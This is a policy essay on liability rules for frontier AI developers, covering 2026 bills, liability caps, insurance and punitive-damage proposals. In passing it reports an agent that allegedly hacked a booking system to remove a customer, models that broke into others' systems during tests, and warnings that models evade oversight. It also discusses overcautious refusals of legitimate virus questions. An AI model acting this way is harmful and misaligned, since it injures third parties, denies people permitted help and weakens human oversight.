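The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a milder companion bill that would designate frontier models as products. Victims could then rely on product liability law without first arguing over whether software is a product. They would still usually have to prove a defect, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) cites that difficulty as a reason for strict liability in its summary of the ARCH Act.

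### Bills in Congress that would widen liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers responsible for harm done by their AI agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue. This matters because an agent's victim may have no connection with the developer. Axios described a case in which a user in Australia asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

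The CLAIM Act would apply to much smaller accidents than the ARCH Act, which may make it more useful for encouraging precaution. Small failures happen often enough for a developer to learn from paying damages for them, and fixing the cause of a minor break-in might also prevent a disastrous one. The CLAIM Act is still a discussion draft that Trahan has not turned into a formal bill.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. It would expose both developers and operators to civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities, a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability. The bill would at least close the gap that Weil identified,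 because nobody would have to show that the agent intended anything.

An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create federal product liability for AI systems while letting states keep stronger rules. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. This would help people whom AI has already injured, though it cannot change the precautions developers took in the past.

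### Safety bills and the risk of a hidden shield

Other proposals deal mainly with what developers must do before an accident. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill contains the core of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under that draft, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers that didn't comply would face civil penalties and court orders.

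Civil penalties go to the government and depend on the violation. A penalty for skipping an audit would be the same whether or not the model later caused a disaster, so it encourages compliance but does not compensate victims. Trahan released the CLAIM Act less than three months after the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that the earlier bill left compensation unresolved.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. These terms come from Reuters' sources, as reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published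 a text by mid-September.

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and most lawsuits over accidents depend on state law. A preemption clause aimed at state AI regulations could therefore also block victims' claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also barred patients from suing over the design of devices that federal regulators had approved. Congress can avoid this result by stating that ordinary lawsuits are still allowed.

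The Senate bill's effect on liability will depend on that clause and on who can enforce the new duty. If victims could sue a developer for failing to design its model safely, their claim would resemble today's negligence claim, but with a clearer standard. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the bill also blocked state lawsuits, developers would be completely shielded from victims' lawsuits without having to publish a safety report. The power to block a release might still do more for safety than any lawsuit.

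The Trump administration has given mixed signals on developer liability. According to The Fulcrum, a federal policy framework from earlier in 2026 recommended that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability. By the fall, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. The two positions conflict most directly when a terrorist uses a model to help make a weapon, because the terrorist is a third party misusing the developer's tool.

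Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026). Its casualty threshold is about half that in SB 3444. A low threshold makes a safety law stricter, because the law applies to more risks, but would make a liability shield more generous, because the shield would excuse more accidents.

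In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would all apply before an accident and would not determine who pays for the damage.

The table compares the proposals that deal directly with who pays. A dash means the proposal offers developers no special protection.

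| Proposal | Cap, full shield or neither | What the developer must do to earn protection | Who checks | Fund for victims | Does gross negligence end the protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Full shield for critical harms | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each model, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Nobody in advance, then a court | None | Only if it amounts to recklessness |
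| California SB 813 | Neither; a defense or presumption in court | Have the model certified | Private bodies licensed by the attorney general | None | It could rebut a presumption of reasonable care |
| RISE Act | Full shield for errors in professional use | Publish details of the model and warn professionals of known failures | Nobody in advance, then a court | None | Only if it amounts to recklessness |
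| ARCH Act | Neither; strict liability for catastrophes | — | — | None | — |
| CLAIM Act | Neither; liability despite reasonable care | — | — | None announced | — |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Neither; liability for failing to limit hacking abilities | — | — | None announced | — |
| AI LEAD Act | Neither; product liability | — | — | None | — |

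## Whether a cap for frontier AI would repeat the trade-off

When Congress capped nuclear liability in 1957, private companies had built hardly any reactors and said they could not go on without protection. Frontier AI developers have already built a large industry without a statutory cap, so it is harder to argue that they need one. How a cap would affect their precaution depends on how much a developer could pay without one and on who else makes the developer careful.

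### Whether developers need a cap

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, about 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

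Investors supplied this money while state law let accident victims sue Anthropic for any amount. Their decision is better evidence than the reactor makers' testimony, because investors lose money if they misjudge the risk. But it shows only that investors accept current law, which protects a careful developer fairly well, and no court has yet made a developer pay for a catastrophe. Investors might be less willing to accept the unlimited strict liability that the Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose.

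The best evidence on the other side is that insurance is scarce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary business policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Insurers have begun to exclude this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, though one of them thought the figure was much lower.

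Private companies have developed AI despite the risk of ruin that supposedly kept them out of nuclear power. Reactor makers in 1956 thought $60 million of insurance, about $540 million in 2019 prices, was far too little, but AI developers went ahead with less insurance than that. One likely reason is that investors in technology companies expect some of them to fail, whereas lenders to electric utilities did not expect utilities to fail.

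Anthropic also says in its S-1 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). A single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Insurance has already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some indemnities with no cap (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), so it has accepted unlimited liability by contract in at least part of its business.

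Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings because investors can sue over a risk the company left out, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it. Anthropic was trying to sell shares at the time, so it evidently expected investors to buy them despite the gap in its insurance.

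The necessity claim may be stronger for developers' customers. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60 percent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors, and more than 90 percent wanted insurance designed for it. Several of the report's contributors work for insurers or brokers, which would gain from selling such policies. But a cap on what developers owe would not help a hospital or bank sued by a victim for using their models.

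Insurers might also withdraw suddenly. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, they stopped offering terrorism cover, which froze construction and grounded aviation, according to Trout and colleagues. A first AI disaster could likewise halt businesses that cannot operate uninsured. Congress responded to the loss of terrorism cover by sharing insurers' losses, so it has a way to keep insurance available without reducing what victims can collect.

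### How much a developer could pay

The Fukushima accident cost the Japanese public far more than TEPCO could pay, but less than the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand. The richest AI developers are therefore judgment-proof only for very large catastrophes, though many smaller developers could not pay for a moderate accident.

Anthropic's spending commitments could change this quickly. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the company's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that a default on one obligation could trigger others. After a disaster, Anthropic might lose customers and still owe those payments. If it went bankrupt owing $100 billion to victims and the full $800 billion to computing suppliers, and all of them had equal priority in dividing $131 billion, victims would receive about 15 cents on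 the dollar. The real figure would probably be higher, because suppliers could rent the computers to someone else and claim less.

A cap would matter most for accidents that the developer could otherwise pay for. Suppose a developer with $131 billion to lose faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. Without a cap, the developer expects to pay $131 million a year, and the public bears the other $869 million of expected annual damage because the developer would go bankrupt. A $10 billion cap would shift another $121 million a year to the public. If the accident would do only $50 billion of damage, the developer could pay for all of it, and the cap would leave victims with $40 billion in uncompensated losses.

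The subsidy claim holds for AI, but the subsidy may be small relative to a large developer's income. A saving of $121 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. On these assumptions, Anthropic would be unlikely to leave the industry without a cap. But nobody knows the real probability of a catastrophic accident, and a chance of 1 in 20 would make the saving fifty times larger.

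### Trout's case for a cap with insurance

The most developed academic case for capping AI liability is Trout's 2024 proposal that developers have limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A developer would pay up to the cap whether or not it was careless, victims could not sue anyone else, and the law would require insurance.

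Trout would make developers solely liable because they can usually prevent such accidents more cheaply than users can. This would reduce lawsuits and let insurers commit more money to each developer, since they would not have to cover its suppliers and customers for the same accident. Price-Anderson has much the same effect because it covers everyone's liability from one pool of money.

Trout defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. A cap set well above a developer's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would therefore leave victims better off than unlimited liability without insurance. Without a cap, Trout argues, premiums would be high enough to prevent even responsible development. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would just do less.

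Compulsory insurance would also correct a bias that favors overconfident companies. If nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, the companies that most underestimate the danger are likely to expand fastest. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. With compulsory insurance, even an overconfident developer would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

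This cap is very different from the ones Congress gave nuclear power and oil. At $200 billion, it would be about twelve times the present nuclear cap and would exceed all of Anthropic's cash. Trout's argument gives no reason to support a cap of $1 billion or $10 billion, which would reduce what a rich developer stands to lose.

The claim about precaution above $200 billion is less convincing, because one of the main precautions in AI is delaying a release. Anthropic says it may delay or restrict a model that needs more testing, and that this could put it at a disadvantage to competitors. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, so that a month's delay would lose it about $560 million in sales. Suppose also that a month of tests would reduce the chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The table gives the smallest reduction in that chance that would justify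 the delay to a developer that considers only its own costs.

| What the developer stands to pay | Reduction in the chance of an accident needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|
| $10 billion, under a low cap | 1 in 18 |
| $131 billion, its own cash | 1 in 230 |
| $200 billion, under Trout's cap with full insurance | 1 in 360 |
| The full $1 trillion | 1 in 1,800 |

If the tests reduced the chance by 1 in 1,000, the developer would skip them under a $200 billion cap and run them under full liability. Probably nobody today can tell a reduction of 1 in 360 from one of 1 in 1,800, as Trout might reply. But a low cap changes the decision much more, and a developer may well be able to tell 1 in 18 from 1 in 230.

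It is also unclear whether less activity would be a loss. A developer that declines to release a dangerous model reduces both its activity and its risk. Whether the public gains depends on how much the model would have benefited people other than the developer and its customers.

### Whether insurers could price and monitor the risk

Trout's plan needs insurers who can tell careful developers from careless ones. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, and so to have good reason to inspect developers and pay for safety research, since no rival could copy the results.

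*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a standard 1982 list of conditions for insurance. These include that losses happen by chance, that insurer and insured both find the premium acceptable, and that the largest possible loss is limited. Frontier AI does badly on the last condition, and a liability cap would meet it only by leaving losses above the cap with someone else.

Insurance for frontier AI is hard to price because models change so fast. An insurer normally starts with small policies and offers more coverage as it collects data on losses. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's losses are a poor guide to this year's models. Nuclear reactors changed slowly, but their insurers had too few accidents to learn from.

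AI losses may also occur all at once. An insurer can survive a fire at one factory because its other customers' factories are unaffected. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one flaw could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day.

Trout and colleagues would have insurers test models directly and base prices partly on the results, much as some cyber insurers hire people to attack a customer's network. This is promising for ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes files, but less so for catastrophes. Mills reports Anthropic's warning that its models are getting better at circumventing oversight and could work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. An outside insurer is unlikely to find problems that the developer cannot. Testing can also cause accidents itself. In evaluations of their hacking skills, four of Anthropic's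 models broke into real systems that belonged to other people.

The amount of cover also matters, because an insurer with $300 million at stake will not spend much on studying a trillion-dollar risk. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but for the worst risks they look instead to a mutual insurer owned by the developers, bonds whose buyers lose money after a catastrophe, special liability laws or the government. Private insurers therefore can't yet deliver Trout's 2024 plan of compulsory insurance under a very high cap.

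### Weil's case for punitive damages

Like the Future of Life Institute, Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers should be strictly liable because frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. But strict liability does nothing about a catastrophe so large that no court could collect the damages. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI.

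Weil proposes charging developers for them in advance. When a model causes a smaller accident related to the catastrophic risk, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a related accident that does $50 million of damage. If a court would add $5 billion of punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment for the catastrophic risk is $1 billion, and it comes due before any catastrophe occurs. But if the smaller accident has only a 1 in 100 chance, the court must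 add $100 billion, which is most of what Anthropic has. The method works best when a dangerous flaw usually causes small accidents first.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a second paper from the same year, makes four objections:

- Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and it might violate the constitutional right to due process.
- Small accidents that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find.
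- Judges and juries would make rough and inconsistent estimates of the connection.
- Developers would get such an unclear signal that they might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety.

The constitutional objection is serious because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are a hundred times the compensation. A legislature could authorize larger awards, but courts might still strike them down.

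Weil has partial answers to the others. Technical researchers could help estimate how closely small accidents are related to catastrophes, so that juries need not guess. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil would therefore base the damages on how much preventing small accidents also helps to prevent catastrophes. This is the right quantity to use, but nobody can measure it yet.

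In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also concedes that liability works badly for a catastrophe that is unlikely to give any warning. Nor can it deal with a race in which one company's progress makes its rivals hurry, because making that company pay for its rivals' accidents would be neither fair nor practical. Even so, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects three other scholars' view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

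### Trout's alternative

Instead of punitive damages, Trout proposes that the government indemnify developers against disasters too large for insurers and charge a fee for each large training run. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To get honest answers, it would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. Answering honestly is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

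Trout designed the proposal partly to avoid a mistake in the early nuclear program. The government charged reactor owners by power output, so the fee gave them no reason to be careful once they had chosen a reactor's size. Trout wants the AI fee to rise with the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. A fee based only on computing power would repeat the mistake, so the fee would also have to fall when a developer made a model of the same size safer.

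The survey can get experts to answer honestly, but they may still be poorly informed and disagree widely, as reactor experts did in 1957. If honest experts put the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fair fee could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. A fee at either end of that range might still be better than none, since the government would bear much of the cost of a disaster anyway. But the government could pay only for disasters it survives, and as Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof in the case of human extinction.

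Trout's and Weil's positions have since moved somewhat closer. By February 2026, Weil's proposals included insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). Weil also contributed to the 2026 report that Trout led, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. They still differ over the cap and whether courts or a government agency should put a price on the worst risks. Neither proposes freeing developers from liability in return for publishing a safety plan.

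### How AI differs from reactors and wells

Academic work now often compares frontier AI with nuclear power, but the comparison can mislead. Under Price-Anderson, every reactor owner needs a license whether it wants the cap or not, and an owner that breaks the rules keeps the cap. Price-Anderson therefore does not show that a cap can persuade companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, although *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does. The Oil Pollution Act is a better example of a limit that companies can lose through bad conduct.

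The table compares the two industries with frontier AI, both under current American law and under Illinois SB 3444, the stalled bill that would shield developers from liability for the worst accidents.

| | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Frontier AI today | Frontier AI under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | License | Permit | None required | None required |
| Money for victims | Insurance and premiums of about $16.3 billion | The company's assets, then a trust fund | The developer's assets and any insurance | None from a developer that qualifies |
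| Must victims prove fault? | Not after a serious release | No | Usually | Carelessness is not enough |
| Limit on the company's liability | Yes | On damages, not cleanup | None | Full shield |
| Does the company lose its own plant? | Usually | Often | Probably not | Probably not |

Licensing is the largest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI. The Supreme Court thought the nuclear cap would do little harm partly because the government reviewed every reactor. AI has no such review, although OpenAI called for licensing in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the White House considered requiring government review in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, but in June settled for a voluntary program. Five leading developers have agreed to government testing before release. Legislators in New York and California removed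 compulsory outside evaluations from their bills before passing them. As with offshore drilling in 2010, weak regulation makes liability a more important reason for care.

A developer also has less to lose directly than a reactor's owner. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the model and the data centers still work afterward. The developer could lose customers, and the government might shut it down, but those losses are less certain than the loss of a reactor in a catastrophic accident.

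Causation may be easier to prove for AI in some cases and harder in others. If an agent breaks into a power grid from a developer's own servers, the logs may show which model did it and each step it took. Radiation leaves no such record of which cancers it caused. But the developer holds the logs, so a victim would need a court order or a reporting law to get them. If an attacker ran a published model on a private computer, there may be no logs at all. If the attacker also used textbooks and search engines, a court would have to decide how much the model helped. Strict liability wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it removes only the need to prove fault.

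National borders also complicate liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's free model. If the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, the company can probably be held liable under local law, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. A fund financed only by American developers would also need a rule on whether to pay foreign victims.

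Misuse by outsiders is a much larger part of the danger from AI than from reactors or wells. An oil company can escape liability by proving that an unrelated third party caused the spill. But Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear operators remain liable for what outsiders do if security was inadequate, and they would apply the same principle to AI. Their rule seems sensible, because a terrorist group will not have the money to compensate victims, while a developer can make its models refuse dangerous requests. SB 3444 would instead excuse a developer from liability for weapons attacks if it was merely careless about its safeguards.

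The size of the cap hardly matters for harms that nobody could pay for. Unless the law also requires insurance, a developer with $131 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe under a $200 billion cap as under no cap. This problem never arose in nuclear law, since even the high estimates for a reactor accident are in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Precaution against the worst AI outcomes has to come mainly from rules that apply before an accident, or from something like Weil's punitive damages or Trout's fees.

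### A safe harbor without a fund

Price-Anderson limited what nuclear companies owed, but it also gave victims a guaranteed fund and, after serious accidents, removed the need to prove fault. A safe harbor like SB 3444 would give AI developers more protection than the nuclear industry received, without giving victims a fund or an easier way to sue. The public would get safety documents, most of which three states already require without offering developers liability protection.

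The shield would also take away victims' chance to have a court find a whole industry careless, which a court can now do in a negligence case. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was liable for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court held the owner liable because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo it could save. A developer that writes its own safety plan and qualifies for immunity by following it would not have to fear such a ruling.

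There is still a respectable case for a safe harbor. Nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and a jury would decide after a disaster, when missed warnings look obvious. One mistaken verdict could ruin a developer that had done everything experts recommended. A safe harbor with clear conditions, known in advance, would let developers plan.

The argument from public benefits is stronger. If a model helps researchers find a new medicine, most of the benefit goes to patients, not the developer. A developer that pays for all the harm it does but receives only part of the benefit will be too cautious. It might, for example, refuse legitimate questions about viruses because one answer in a million could help a terrorist. Those refusals would hurt biologists, much as a utility hurts its customers when it cuts off their power to avoid starting a wildfire. Reducing such a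 developer's liability could lead it to make better decisions.

These arguments support some protection for developers, but they do not justify omitting a fund. A cap set at the size of a guaranteed fund would also tell developers in advance the most they could owe. It might do so more reliably than SB 3444, under which a court would have to decide after the disaster whether the developer had been reckless. If everyone gains from AI, it is hard to see why the victims of one accident should bear the losses. Tran doubts that the public should underwrite private AI risks at all, since the public benefit is less clear than it is for vaccines. Even when Congress shielded the makers of childhood vaccines from most lawsuits in 1986, it set up a fund for injured children and paid for it with a tax on each dose.

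Leading developers could probably afford a fund. If five of them each promised up to $20 billion after a disaster, victims would have $100 billion, about six times the nuclear pool. Each developer would pay 20 cents of every dollar of damage up to that amount, whereas the owner of one reactor pays about one cent once the insurance runs out. Because they would pay for one another's accidents, the developers would have reason to inspect one another, as reactor owners do. But they are also fierce competitors and might refuse to share what they know. Congress would also have to decide what a new developer without $20 billion should contribute. A flat charge would keep small companies out, and a charge based only on size would not reward safer companies.
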